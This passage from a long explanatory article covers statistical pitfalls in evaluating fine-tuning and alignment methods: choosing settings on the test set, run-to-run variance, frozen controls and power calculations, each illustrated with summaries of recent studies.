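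Some users can't tune at all. Their simulator may be too slow, or they may not have one, or trying a bad setting may be dangerous.

Jordan and colleagues would therefore evaluate only "complete" algorithms, which need no settings from the user. A complete algorithm might adapt its settings as it learns, or draw them at random from a stated range. With random draws, each run uses new settings, so bad settings affect both the average and the error bar. In the invented example, A would then do better than B, because it gives fewer harmful answers when averaged over settings.

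Patterson and colleagues point out a drawback of random draws, which is that someone has to choose a sensible range. Most people would also start with a recommended setting instead of a random one, so testing a single shared setting is closer to what they would experience. Random draws are more useful for showing how badly a method can fail when nobody knows how to set it.

### The best of ten equally good settings

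Test-set selection can produce a gain even if no setting is better than any other. Suppose B is no improvement on A, and every setting of B has a true harmful rate of 12%, which is the rate it would show over endless prompts of the same kind. On 300 prompts, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is

√(0.12 × 0.88 / 300) ≈ 0.019, or 1.9 points

The researchers try ten settings on the test prompts and report the one with the fewest harmful answers. If the ten sampling errors are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, the lowest score will on average be 1.54 standard errors below the true rate:

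12% − 1.54 × 1.88 points ≈ 9.1%

The paper would report about 27 harmful answers instead of 36. With 20 settings, the lowest rate of harmful answers would average about 8.5%, close to the 8% in the example. On new prompts, the winning setting would again give harmful answers 12% of the time.

The errors aren't independent, though, because all ten models answer the same 300 prompts. If the sample happens to have many easy prompts, all ten scores improve together and the gaps between them stay the same. Picking the best score inflates the result only through prompts on which the models differ.

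Let *d* be the share of prompts on which one of two settings gives a harmful answer and the other doesn't. If this share is the same for every pair of settings, the expected best of ten on *n* prompts is

0.12 − 1.54 × √(*d* / 2*n*)

With independent errors, two settings would differ on about 21% of the prompts, or 63 out of 300, and the formula gives 9.1% again. If they differ on only 15 prompts (5%), the expected best is 10.6%, and the bias falls from 2.9 points to 1.4. Researchers can count these disagreements in saved answers to estimate how much their own selection might have helped.

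The reported score still includes the error that all the settings share. But if A answered the same prompts, its score includes much of the same error, which largely cancels when the paper compares A with B.

### An automatic search that saw the test data

Zhang and Zhao (2026) found this problem in their own software, Orcetra, which tries many standard machine-learning models on a table of data and keeps the best. In *Winning by Peeking*, they compared Orcetra with two similar, established programs, FLAML and AutoGluon, on 513 datasets, with a nominal limit of 60 seconds per dataset. Orcetra had the best score on 57.1% of the datasets, AutoGluon on 21.6% and FLAML on 10.9%.

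Orcetra had two unfair advantages. It scored every candidate model on the test data and reported the highest score, whereas the competing systems chose their models using only the training data. It also checked elapsed time only between candidates, and its median running time was 120 seconds, compared with 70 for FLAML and 62 for AutoGluon.

Zhang and Zhao corrected both faults, gave each program an equal share of the machine, and re-ran 143 of the datasets. Orcetra's win rate on these datasets fell from 59.4% to 34.3%. FLAML won 28.0% and AutoGluon 27.3%, and chance could explain Orcetra's remaining lead over each.

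Despite the paper's title, most of the 25-point fall in Orcetra's win rate probably came from unequal compute. On 104 datasets, Zhang and Zhao recorded both a validation score and a test score for every candidate in the same search. Orcetra's win rate was 37.5% when they chose by test score and 32.7% when they chose by validation score. That difference of 4.8 points is five datasets. They attribute most of the rest of the fall to compute.

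They reached that conclusion largely by elimination, and one of their earlier experiments complicates it. In a 30-second comparison between only Orcetra and FLAML, the median running times were almost equal (30.0 and 31.3 seconds), but Orcetra still won on 78.4% of the datasets, compared with 51% in the corrected 60-second comparison. Test-set selection may therefore have mattered more in the original experiments than the 4.8 points suggest. The corrected searches also tried fewer candidates (a median of 16, against an estimated 40 before). The paper still has placeholders for some figures from the corrected run, so the results may change.

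Choosing by test score raised Orcetra's reported accuracy on classification tasks by only 0.27 points on average. A common formula, which multiplies the standard error by √(2 ln *K*) for *K* candidates, predicts an increase of 1.30 points. Zhang and Zhao attribute the difference mainly to the candidates sharing test items.

The formula also exaggerates the gain for two other reasons. For ten candidates it gives 2.15 standard errors instead of 1.54, which would turn the 9.1% in the invented example into 8.0%. And it gives the gain over an average candidate, while the 0.27 points are a gain over the candidate that validation chose, which is usually better than average.

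A bias of 0.27 points can still change the outcome of many comparisons. Orcetra's median lead over the better of its two rivals was only 0.10 points on classification tasks. The bias also varied by dataset, from zero on two-thirds of them, where choosing by either score gave equally good models, to 3.25 points on one.

### Tuning 36,000 models on the test set

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect for ordinary hyperparameter searches. They define the "adaptive overfitting gap" as

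gap = test accuracy of the setting with the best test score − test accuracy of the setting with the best validation score

Both settings come from the same search, so the gap can't be negative. They used eight models on each of five tasks, and ran 30 searches per model with 30 random settings in each. Every search used a fresh split of the data. These are the results for three of the tasks:

| Task | Average gap for each model (points) | Run-to-run standard deviation (points) | Searches with no gap |
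|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D (simplified digits) | 0.72 to 1.56 | 1.76 to 2.54 | 41.2% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.08 to 0.18 | 0.21 to 0.29 | 48.3% |
| MRPC (recognising paraphrases) | 0.99 to 1.58 | 1.21 to 1.41 | 12.9% |

When there was no gap, choosing on validation data and choosing on test data had almost always led to the same setting. This happens most often when one setting is clearly better than the others. MRPC is probably the best guide to alignment tests, because it also involves fine-tuning a language model and scoring it on a small test set.

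Fregonara and colleagues report a statistically significant gap for all 40 combinations of model and task. This is almost guaranteed, because the gap can't be negative and a few positive values are enough for significance. The sizes of the gaps are more informative. They describe these as small compared with natural variation between runs, but averaging 30 runs would shrink that variation to less than a fifth and leave the bias unchanged.

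They argue that tuning on the test set is tolerable, mainly because doing so for every model hardly changed the rankings. The order stayed the same on three tasks, and one pair of adjacent models swapped places on each of the other two.

This holds only if researchers treat every model alike. On MRPC, RoBERTa averaged 85.96% with settings chosen on validation data and 87.13% with settings chosen on test data. DeBERTa averaged 86.23% with settings chosen on validation data, so RoBERTa would overtake it if only RoBERTa's settings were chosen on test data. The same one-sided advantage would reverse the order of five of the seven neighbouring pairs in the MRPC ranking. Researchers may give a new method this advantage by tuning it on the test set and copying the baseline's score.

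Each search also tried only 30 random settings, and people who look at each result before choosing the next setting might overfit more. On new photographs that other researchers had collected to match CIFAR-10, the settings chosen on the old test set did no better than those chosen on validation data, which confirmed that the gap wasn't a real improvement.

Fregonara and colleagues want researchers to disclose when they tune settings on the test set. That would help, but readers also need to know whether the baseline was tuned that way.

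### Checkpoints, layers, strengths and prompts

Researchers make many choices after training that they don't think of as tuning, such as which checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training) to keep. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) examined 75 fine-tuning runs on maths and commonsense questions, with at least ten checkpoints in each. They used half of the test items to pick the most accurate checkpoint, then compared it with the final one. The chosen checkpoint scored 1.33 points higher on that half and 0.05 points higher on the other half.

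Choosing checkpoints on separate validation data didn't help much either. Across 60 maths runs with about 300 validation examples, choosing the most accurate checkpoint gained 0.01 points over keeping the last one (95% confidence interval −0.33 to 0.35), while choosing the one with the lowest validation loss lost 0.70 points. Keeping the final checkpoint is therefore a good default for SFT on small datasets, and it avoids selection bias.

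The final checkpoint may be a worse default in reinforcement learning. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the final checkpoint was the best choice in only 2 of 12 comparisons, and that choosing by validation reward was never the best. However, the paper uses these comparisons to support its own selection method, and the gains it highlights on AMC 2023, 2.5 to 5 points, amount to one or two problems out of 40.

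Activation steering involves even more choices, because researchers have to pick the layer and the strength, often for each behaviour. *Painless Activation Steering* (2025) searched 18 layers and strengths from 0.25 to 32 on 15 behaviours, using validation data. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) compared sources of steering directions. For each source, they tried four layers to read from, four to steer and a range of strengths, then kept the best score on the evaluation questions. These scores are probably too high, because they are the best of many settings on only 70 to 100 questions per behaviour. The comparison between sources is safer, because every source had the same search. Ye and colleagues also repeated the main comparisons with settings chosen on separate questions, and the differences persisted.

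Choosing settings on separate validation questions keeps the test score unbiased, but the choice can still be unreliable if there are few of those questions. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) used 50 multiple-choice questions for validation and 50 for testing, the same sizes as earlier work. If a steered model shows the behaviour half the time, its score on 50 questions has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. A search could therefore easily choose the wrong layer, though the test score would still be an unbiased measure of how well that layer works. The paper reduces this problem by basing its conclusions on 15 combinations of behaviour and model taken together.

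A fixed rule could reduce the need to tune the steering strength for each behaviour. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), which calls the current choice of strength "largely heuristic", suggests first finding the strength at which the model's output breaks down. Below that limit, the researcher would pick the strength at which the output most expresses the concept while the loss in text quality stays under a set threshold. The rule still requires a way to measure the concept, so researchers can't use it to steer a model away from a failure that nobody has noticed.

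The wording of a prompt is also a setting. If researchers try ten instructions on the 300 test prompts and report the best result, the same calculation applies as for ten training settings. When the prompted model is the baseline, choosing its prompt this way makes the baseline look too good and the new method's gain look too small.

### Keeping the choice out of the score

The simplest remedy is to choose settings on validation data and use the test set once. If there aren't enough labelled prompts for two good-sized sets, researchers can use nested validation, which uses the same prompts for both purposes but never scores a model on prompts that were used to choose it. In the invented example, the researchers could divide the 300 prompts into five groups of 60, choose B's setting using four groups, score it on the fifth, and repeat until each group had served once as the test. The average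 of the five scores estimates how well the whole procedure works, including the choice of setting. It doesn't describe any one model, because the chosen setting may differ between rounds. If the prompts aren't used in training, the researchers can do all this without new training runs by reusing the answers from their original search.

When the claim is about unforeseen harms, researchers should hold out whole kinds of harm rather than divide the prompts at random. If fraud prompts appear in every group, the researchers are still tuning on fraud. With six kinds of harm, they would choose settings on five, score on the sixth, and repeat until each kind has been held out once. They also have to remove any training examples about the held-out kind, so testing 20 settings could take 120 training runs per method instead of 20.

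Using one setting for all problems takes less compute and leaves fewer chances to benefit from luck. Researchers who try 20 settings separately on each of six kinds of harm have six chances to pick a setting that scored well by luck, rather than one chance with a shared setting. The shared setting may still work only on the problems used to choose it, so a claim about new kinds of harm also needs held-out problems. If users might tune for their own problem, the paper can report scores for both separate and shared settings.

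Researchers who use an automatic search can also measure the bias directly, as Zhang and Zhao did. The software records every candidate's test score but never uses it to make a decision. Afterwards, the researchers compare the best test score with that of the candidate selected on validation data. This matters most for automated searches over alignment methods, which can try far more candidates than a person would.

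## Measuring how much repeated runs differ

Choosing settings on separate data removes one bias, but the final score still describes a single trained model. If the researchers in the invented example retrained A with the same settings and a new seed, it might give harmful answers 10% or 14% of the time. B's 8% is hard to interpret without knowing how much the rate varies between runs.

### Where the variation comes from

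Some of the randomness comes from training. LoRA starts one of its two small matrices, *V*, at random values, and most training software shuffles the examples. Methods that train a model on its own answers, such as RLVR, also sample those answers at random, so two runs soon learn from different answers.

Hardware can add variation that no seed controls. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so a processor that adds the same numbers in a different order can get a slightly different total. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested how much such a difference can grow. They copied a partly trained network, changed one copy very slightly, and trained both on the same examples in the same order. Early in training from scratch, changing a single weight reliably led the copies to different solutions. Pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable, although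 this varied between tasks, and extra pretraining sometimes made a language model less stable. The study compares weights, losses and internal representations rather than benchmark scores, and it shows that the copies become different models without showing that either becomes better.

Testing adds more variation, because the test items are a sample of all the items researchers might have used, and at any temperature above zero the answers are samples too. Even at temperature zero, an answer can depend on which other requests the server processes in the same batch. Chance also affects the starting model, because its developers could have pretrained it with a different random seed.

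An error bar covers only what varied in the data behind it:

| Error bar | Covers | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Interval calculated from one model's scores on the test items | Choice of items, sampled test answers | Retraining, starting model |
| Spread over repeated tests of one trained model | Sampled test answers, batching | Choice of items, retraining, starting model |
| Spread over fine-tuning seeds | Initial adapter weights, data order, sampled training answers, sampled test answers | Choice of items, starting model |
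| Spread over models pretrained and fine-tuned with different seeds | All of the training randomness, sampled test answers | Choice of items |

If researchers report 12% ± 3.7 points for A, calculated from its 300 answers, the margin therefore doesn't measure how much the score would change if they trained A again. The repeated AIME tests described earlier don't measure this either, because they used the same trained models each time.

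### The variance of a gap

Suppose researchers train each method *S* times and test every model on the same *N* items, with *K* sampled answers to each item. The variance of the gap between the two methods' average scores (the square of its standard error) is approximately

σ²ᵢₜₑₘ / *N* + 2σ²ᵣᵤₙ / *S* + 2σ²ₐₙₛ / (*SNK*)

Here σ²ᵢₜₑₘ measures how much one method's advantage over the other varies from item to item. It would be zero if B were safer than A by the same amount on every prompt. σ²ᵣᵤₙ measures how much a method's true score changes from one training run to the next, and it is doubled because both methods have this noise. The last term comes from sampling answers, and σ²ₐₙₛ is the average variance of a single answer to a given item.

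The run term doesn't depend on the number of items, *N*, so testing on more items can't reduce it. More items give a more precise comparison of the same two models, but if B's one run was lucky, the result still includes that luck.

In the invented example, suppose that both models gave harmful answers to 15 of the 300 prompts, A alone did so on another 21, and B alone on another 9. The prompt-by-prompt differences give a standard error of 1.8 points. The four-point gap is 2.2 times the standard error, which would count as significant in most papers. But this standard error includes only the variation from choosing prompts and sampling answers. If each method's true score also varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the standard error of the gap rises to 2.8 points, and the gap is only 1.4 times the standard error.

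The next table shows what different designs would achieve, assuming σ²ᵢₜₑₘ = 0.04 and σ²ₐₙₛ = 0.03, which are consistent with those counts:

| Prompts | Answers per prompt | Runs per method | Standard error of the gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 1 | 2.8 |
| 300 | 10 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 3,000 | 1 | 1 | 2.2 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1 | 2.1 |
| 300 | 1 | 5 | 1.6 |
| 3,000 | 1 | 5 | 1.0 |

Five runs on 300 prompts give a smaller error than one run on unlimited prompts.

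The formula is approximate in three ways. A run may do unusually badly on a few prompts, which adds a term that shrinks with more runs and more prompts but not with more answers per prompt. If the two methods have different run variances, the sum of those variances replaces 2σ²ᵣᵤₙ. The formula also treats the starting model as fixed, so it can't be used to judge whether B would beat A from a different starting model.

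### One recipe, three seeds

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) measured run noise only after it had misled them. They were fine-tuning large models with LoRA to reason in Greek. When accuracy didn't improve, they blamed the training data and spent several weeks building five more datasets. Then they retrained one configuration of a 36-billion-parameter Qwen model with new seeds, which changed only the initial adapter weights and the order of the data.

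The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on 1,000 questions. That 7.7-point range was larger than every difference between datasets and recipes that the researchers had been trying to explain. For example, a model trained on the 15,607 examples with the best-structured reasoning scored 69.5, and one trained on the same number of randomly chosen examples scored 69.0.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe the training variation as roughly twice the sampling error, which they put at ±3.4 points. They seem to be comparing the full range across runs with half the width of the sampling interval, and these aren't comparable. If ±3.4 is the usual 95% margin, the standard error is about 1.7 points, and the standard deviation between runs (4.4 points) is about 2.5 times that. But three runs give only a very rough estimate of the standard deviation, and by their own calculation the true value could be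 anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

Much of the drop in the bad run may come from formatting. That run left out the requested final answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two. Its score on logic questions was also about 20 points lower. Other measures differed little between runs. All three models almost always reasoned in Greek, and the typical length of their reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. Run noise therefore depends on the measurement as well as the training, so a team can't measure it on one benchmark and assume it will be the same on another.

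One accuracy difference, however, was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0008). It was a 6.9-point difference between training recipes, compared across 15 separately trained models. It was detectable even though it was smaller than the 7.7-point range between single runs, because averaging over many runs reduced the noise.

### Luck in the starting model

Repeating only the fine-tuning doesn't show how much the results depend on the starting model. Yang and Park (2026) studied this in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* by pretraining 278 small language models that differed only in their seeds. The six-layer models learned from character strings that stated facts about cities on a map, such as the distance between two of them. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model to work out the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In each fine-tuning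 example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The generalisation test mixed cities from the two groups.

The models' final pretraining losses were all within a 5% band, but their accuracy on mixed groups ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Of the 278 models, 216 stayed below 0.205, Yang and Park's threshold for real generalisation, and only 15 reached 0.30. Pretraining loss was little help in finding those 15, since only 2 of them were among the 27 models with the lowest loss. Accuracy on the familiar kind of question didn't help identify them either.

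Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the models with 14 seeds each. Changing the seed made little difference except for models near the boundary between good and bad. Repeating the fine-tuning from only one starting model would have shown a small spread and missed most of the variation.

The sevenfold range is a poor guide to large models. It compares the extremes of 278 tiny models on a test designed to be hard to generalise to, and each score is the highest the model reached at any point in fine-tuning. Yang and Park repeated one of their findings in Pythia, a family of real language models that its developers pretrained several times with different seeds. Copying the internal representations of a model with a strong seed into one with a weak seed raised the weak model's accuracy on a two-step reasoning test. With 160 million parameters, it reached 0.403, compared with 0.256 for a control.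 This is good evidence that pretraining seeds leave differences that matter later, at least in models of up to 410 million parameters, but it doesn't show how large the spread would be in a model with billions.

Because A and B both begin from the same starting model, a lucky one distorts the comparison only if it favours one of them, which can happen. Yang and Park also tried a form of fine-tuning that limits changes to the model's representations. On the familiar kind of question, its accuracy ranged from 0.10 to 0.86 depending on the starting model, while ordinary fine-tuning had a median of 0.89. A researcher with only one starting model could have found the restricted method either nearly as good as ordinary fine-tuning or useless.

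### Gains and losses without any training

In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) used frozen controls to measure how much apparent learning comes from the evaluation alone. They studied self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers, by training Qwen3-8B with LoRA for three rounds of 256 maths problems. One method, STaR, fine-tunes the model on its own solutions that reach the correct answer. Another has no answer key and fine-tunes it on the solutions that agree with its most common answer. For comparison, they also trained the model on solutions from the much larger gpt-oss-120b.

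Average accuracy can rise while a model loses some of its abilities, so Xu and colleagues counted the problems that each model gained and lost. They did the same for a frozen control, a copy of Qwen3-8B that they evaluated repeatedly without training it.

Many such studies take one answer per problem at temperature zero, known as greedy decoding. Measured this way on 200 problems from MATH-500, the frozen model appeared to learn 6 problems and lose 9. Xu and colleagues then used 128 sampled answers per problem instead. They counted a problem as newly solved only if at least 59% of the answers were right, and as newly lost only if fewer than 41% were. Almost all the false changes disappeared:

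| Problems | Number | Status changed with one greedy answer | Status changed with 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 sample | 200 | 15 | 1 |
| AIME 2025 and 2026 | 60 | 4 | 0 |
| Maths problems of medium difficulty for this model | 1,163 | 220 | 9 |

The greedy answers showed a loss on one problem that the model solved 89.8% of the time in both evaluations, and a gain on another where its success rate fell from 13.3% to 2.3%.

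Greedy decoding involves no random sampling, so something else had to cause the changes. Xu and colleagues suspected batching, and tested it by running the 200 problems twice with 64 requests in progress at once, then twice with one request at a time. The verdict changed between runs on 16 problems with 64 requests at once, and on 4 problems with one at a time. A different batch changes the order of some additions, which can change the last digits of a token's score. If two tokens are nearly tied, this can make the model pick the other one, and everything after it may differ. Two answers to one geometry problem matched for 1,523 characters before diverging, and ended in 180 and 120. The 4 changes seen with one request at a time probably came from other users' requests on the same hosted service, or from the hardware.

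The losses in the trained models were mostly real. On the 1,163 problems, STaR gained 149 and lost 106, while its average accuracy rose by 5.6 points. Majority-vote training gained 145 and lost 88. Each trained model was evaluated four times, including once before training. The frozen control needed the same number of evaluations because a borderline problem can change status each time it is evaluated. The frozen model lost 5 problems with two evaluations and a median of 8 with four.

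A frozen control doesn't change, so it can't reveal an error that appears only after training. The model that learned from gpt-oss-120b copied its teacher's long-winded style, and the share of its answers that hit the output limit rose from 16.5% to 65.3% after one round. It ended with 177 lost problems, more than with either self-training method.

### A ranking that changed with the seed

Xu and colleagues repeated both self-training methods with two more seeds, scoring every run on the same 175 problems. The table shows the number of problems lost for each one gained, so lower is better:

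| Seed | STaR | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 1.53 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 1.33 |

Majority-vote training looks less destructive than STaR with the first seed but much worse with either of the other two, where it loses more problems than it gains. Its accuracy changed by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points across the three seeds, whereas STaR gained between 5.6 and 6.9 points every time.

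An interval calculated over test items would not have shown this. For the first majority-vote run, Xu and colleagues calculated a 95% interval of 0.46 to 0.79 by resampling the 1,163 problems, and both later runs fell far outside it. They conclude that such intervals understate the uncertainty by about a factor of three. That factor may be too high, because the later runs used fewer problems and each ratio in the table is based on only 31 to 48 changes. But the intervals do understate the uncertainty, because they leave out the variation from retraining.

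### A safety result that didn't repeat

Xu and colleagues also tested whether self-training made the model less willing to refuse harmful requests. Their first test used ten prompts, so a changed response to one prompt can move the refusal rate by 10 points. The rate under STaR fell by that amount, and the result was easy to believe because other studies had reported similar damage.

They wrote a larger test with 50 prompts and four answers to each, then ran it three times on the same saved models, so only the sampled answers differed between runs. For majority-vote training, the change in refusals was −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points. The second result was statistically significant, with an interval from −19.6 to −3.4, but neither of the others supported it.

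The four answers to each prompt tend to agree, so the 200 answers carried less information than answers to 200 separate prompts would have. Allowing for this raised the standard error from about 3.4 points to about 5. Xu and colleagues conclude that any real change is smaller than about 11 points, which is slightly too confident, because 11 points is roughly the smallest change the test would usually detect, not an upper limit on the true change. The results are compatible with either no harm or a fall in refusals large enough to matter in practice.

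### Why one frozen control isn't enough

Measurements of a frozen control are noisy too. Xu and colleagues showed this by checking a common test of whether training has given a model a new ability. The test counts the problems that the starting model failed in all 128 attempts but the trained model solved at least once. When they applied it to two evaluations of the same frozen model on AIME problems, the model appeared to gain 7 of the 25 problems it had failed, solving each exactly once in 128 attempts.

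Requiring two correct answers instead of one seemed to prevent false gains, which fell from seven to zero. Majority-vote training still gained 1 problem out of 21 (4.8%) under the stricter rule, which looked like a small but real effect.

But the zero came from a single pair of evaluations. Every experiment had begun by evaluating the same untrained model, so Xu and colleagues had 11 evaluations of it, or 110 ordered pairs. Across those pairs, the stricter rule gave a false-gain rate of 5.8% on average and 13.6% at worst. The 4.8% from majority-vote training was no higher than an untrained model would get by chance.

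Their estimate that nine evaluations are needed to measure this rate to within 2 points is optimistic. They based it on the fact that every set of nine from their 11 gave a similar answer, but any two such sets share at least seven evaluations, so the sets would agree fairly well even if all 11 were unusual. The paper's interval for all 11, from 3.8% to 7.8%, is a better guide, and it suggests that even 11 evaluations only just achieve that precision.

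They eventually combined the 11 evaluations of the frozen starting model, which gave 1,408 attempts per problem, and tested whether each trained model's success rate on each problem was significantly higher than the starting model's. To check the test, they held out each frozen evaluation in turn and treated it as a trained model, and found no false gains. On 22 problems that the starting model solved rarely or never, learning from the larger model produced 8 to 11 significant gains in each run, and self-training produced at most 2. On the ten problems that the starting model had never solved, the difference between the two methods could have been due to chance.

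A frozen control isn't always necessary. For scores based on 128 sampled answers, Xu and colleagues found that a simple probability calculation predicted almost as many false changes as they measured. The calculation failed for greedy answers, where it predicted no false changes.

### Training that varies little

Repeated runs sometimes differ only slightly. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to solve programming problems, with three seeds for each of three versions of the reward. After 6,000 steps, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 0.5 points or less for the 32-billion-parameter runs and about 0.7 to 1.0 points for the 7-billion-parameter runs. The rates of particular failures varied more. On hard problems, the share of programs that gave wrong answers or crashed had a standard deviation of up to 3.3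 points.

Other groups of three runs have covered a wide range:

| Training | Standard deviation between runs (points) |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on programming, 32 billion parameters (Zheng and colleagues) | 0.5 or less |
| Reinforcement learning on programming, 7 billion (Zheng and colleagues) | 0.7 to 1.0 |
| STaR, 8 billion (Xu and colleagues) | 0.8 |
| SFT on general tasks, 70 billion (Lambert and colleagues) | 1.3 |
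| Majority-vote training, 8 billion (Xu and colleagues) | 3.5 |
| SFT for Greek reasoning, 36 billion (Kirouane and Petrocheilos) | 4.4 |

Each figure is a rough estimate. When three runs give a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the true value could be as high as about 3 points, although that is unlikely for the programming models because the figures agree across several rewards.

Model size doesn't fully explain the variation, since the Greek model was among the largest and varied the most. Reinforcement learning isn't always stable either. Xu and colleagues used reinforcement learning on majority votes to train Qwen3-8B three times on the same problems, with a different seed each time. Accuracy on AIME started at about 18%, and after one round it was 20.8%, 0.0% and 29.5%. The run at 0.0% had already collapsed into endless repetition, and the other two collapsed over the next two rounds.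 Zheng and colleagues' runs may have stayed close together because they used a very low learning rate and strict limits on each update, but neither study varied these settings one at a time.

The two self-training methods in the table used the same model and the same kind of problems, but one varied about four times as much between runs as the other. So a team that measures run-to-run variation for one method can't assume that another has the same amount.

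### Measuring the noise floor

The noise floor is the amount of change that appears when nothing has improved. A team can measure it in six steps, ideally before it starts comparing methods, so that it doesn't spend weeks explaining differences that are only noise:

1. Run the frozen control several times, with as many checkpoints as the trained models will have. Calculate every statistic that the paper will report, including counts of gained and lost items. Starting scores from earlier experiments count as extra repeats if the evaluation was identical.
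2. Train A at least three times with the same settings, changing the seed for the adapter weights, the data order and any sampled training answers. Do the same for B.
3. Test every model on the same items, with several sampled answers to each, and calculate the standard deviation between runs for each method.
4. Test one of the trained models several times to measure answer noise, and subtract its variance from the variance between runs. What remains estimates σ²ᵣᵤₙ.
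5. Put the estimates into the variance formula and compare the gap with the resulting standard error. Report every run's score as well, because an average hides a run that collapsed.
6. If the claim is meant to cover more than one starting model, repeat the comparison on others. Different model families are a reasonable substitute when no one has released the same model with several pretraining seeds.

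In the invented example, suppose three runs of A gave harmful answers 10%, 12% and 15% of the time, a standard deviation of 2.5 points. If repeated tests of one model had a standard deviation of 1 point, the run noise would be √(2.5² − 1²), or about 2.3 points. With three equally noisy runs of B, the same 300 prompts and the earlier values for the other two terms, the standard error of the gap would be about 2.4 points, so a four-point gap would be suggestive at best.

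## Deciding how many runs and test items are needed

The invented comparison used three runs per method on 300 prompts, which gave a standard error of about 2.4 points, too large to establish a four-point gap. With a rough estimate of the noise, the researchers could have predicted this before training anything and calculated how many runs and prompts they needed to detect a difference of a given size.

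### False positives, false negatives and power

In a significance test, the *p*-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two methods were equally good. Most researchers call a gap significant when *p* is below 0.05.

A false positive is a significant result when the methods don't differ. With a significance threshold of 0.05, this happens in 5% of such comparisons. A false negative is a non-significant result when the methods do differ. Statistical power is the probability of avoiding a false negative when the true difference has a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80% power. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that an experiment can detect with that power.

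Researchers don't know the true difference in advance, so it is sensible to plan for the smallest difference that would matter in practice. Some instead calculate power after the experiment, from the difference they observed. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) advises against this because the result only restates the *p*-value. For example, an observed difference with a *p*-value of exactly 0.05 implies a power of about 50% in any experiment.

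### How many prompts

Suppose that the true rates of harmful answers are *p* for method A and *q* for method B, and that the errors in the two measured rates are independent. To detect the difference with 80% power at the 0.05 threshold, each method needs

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)² prompts

The multiplier 7.85 comes from (1.96 + 0.84)². A measured gap must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant. If the true difference is 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold, 80% of results will be significant. For 90% power, the multiplier is 10.5.

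In the invented example, the standard error of the gap is

√[(0.12 × 0.88 + 0.08 × 0.92) / 300] ≈ 0.024, or 2.4 points

The four-point gap is therefore 1.6 standard errors, which gives a *p*-value of about 0.10. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.8 to 8.8 points, so B could be slightly worse than A, or its true lead could be more than twice the measured one.

If the true rates are 12% and 8%, the formula gives about 880 prompts per method. With 300 prompts per method, the power is only 37%. The minimum detectable effect is then 6.4 points, so B's true rate would have to be 5.6% or lower for the test to detect its advantage reliably.

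### How many runs

The equivalent formula for two averages gives the number of training runs. If each method's score has a standard deviation of σ between runs and the true difference is δ, each method needs

*S* = 7.85 × 2σ² / δ² runs

Suppose σ is 2.5 points, which is within the range found by the studies in the previous section. For a four-point difference, *S* is 6.1. This is slightly too low because the formula treats σ as known, while researchers would have to estimate it from the same few runs. Welch's *t*-test allows for this and for one method being noisier than the other. With that test, seven runs per method give about 78% power and eight give about 84%, before allowing for the limited number of prompts.

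With one run each, the total standard error is √(2.4² + 2 × 2.5²), or about 4.3 points. The power is then about 15%, so the experiment would miss a real four-point improvement about 85% of the time.

If the researchers ignored run noise and both methods had a true rate of 12%, they would find a significant difference 24% of the time instead of 5%.

Eight runs on 300 prompts produce 2,400 answers per method, but it is a mistake to count these as 2,400 independent tests of the method. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, calls this pseudoreplication and recommends reducing each run to one score before comparing the methods, which leaves eight scores per method. The comparison still doesn't account for the choice of prompts, because every run used the same 300.

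Researchers can also pair the runs by giving A and B the same seed. If shared choices such as the order of the data make both scores rise or fall together, the differences within pairs vary less and fewer runs are needed. The required number of pairs is 7.85*s*² / δ², where *s* is the standard deviation of those differences.

### Why significant results from small experiments are too large

With one run each and a standard error of 4.3 points, only a gap above about 8.4 points would be significant. That is twice the true difference, so any significant result in B's favour would overstate B's advantage at least twofold. Significant gaps would average about 10.6 points, and roughly one in 80 would favour A.

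Card and colleagues work through a similar case without noise between runs. Two models take a 500-item test, and their true accuracies differ by 2 points. On 90% of the items, the models are either both right or both wrong. The test detects the difference about 25% of the time, and statistically significant results overstate it by a factor of 1.9 on average. With 2,000 items, the power rises to nearly 80% and the exaggeration falls to a factor of 1.1.

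A significant result from a small experiment may be a lucky run of a method whose true effect is small, even though an effect large enough to show up despite the noise can look especially convincing. If researchers mostly publish significant results, published small experiments will overstate how much new methods help, even if everyone reports their results honestly. Later studies will then tend to find smaller gains.

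### Test sets too small for the gains they measure

Card and colleagues applied these calculations to GLUE, a group of language-understanding tests that most researchers in the field were using at the time. They collected 57 claims of a new best score from 14 papers. Then they estimated the smallest improvement over the best existing model that each test set could detect with 80% power:

| Test | Items | Minimum detectable effect (points) | Average claimed gain (points) |
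|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI (what a pronoun refers to) | 147 | 5.26 | 1.72 |
| MRPC (recognising paraphrases) | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 (positive or negative reviews) | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| RTE (whether one text implies another) | 3,000 | 1.23 | 3.89 |
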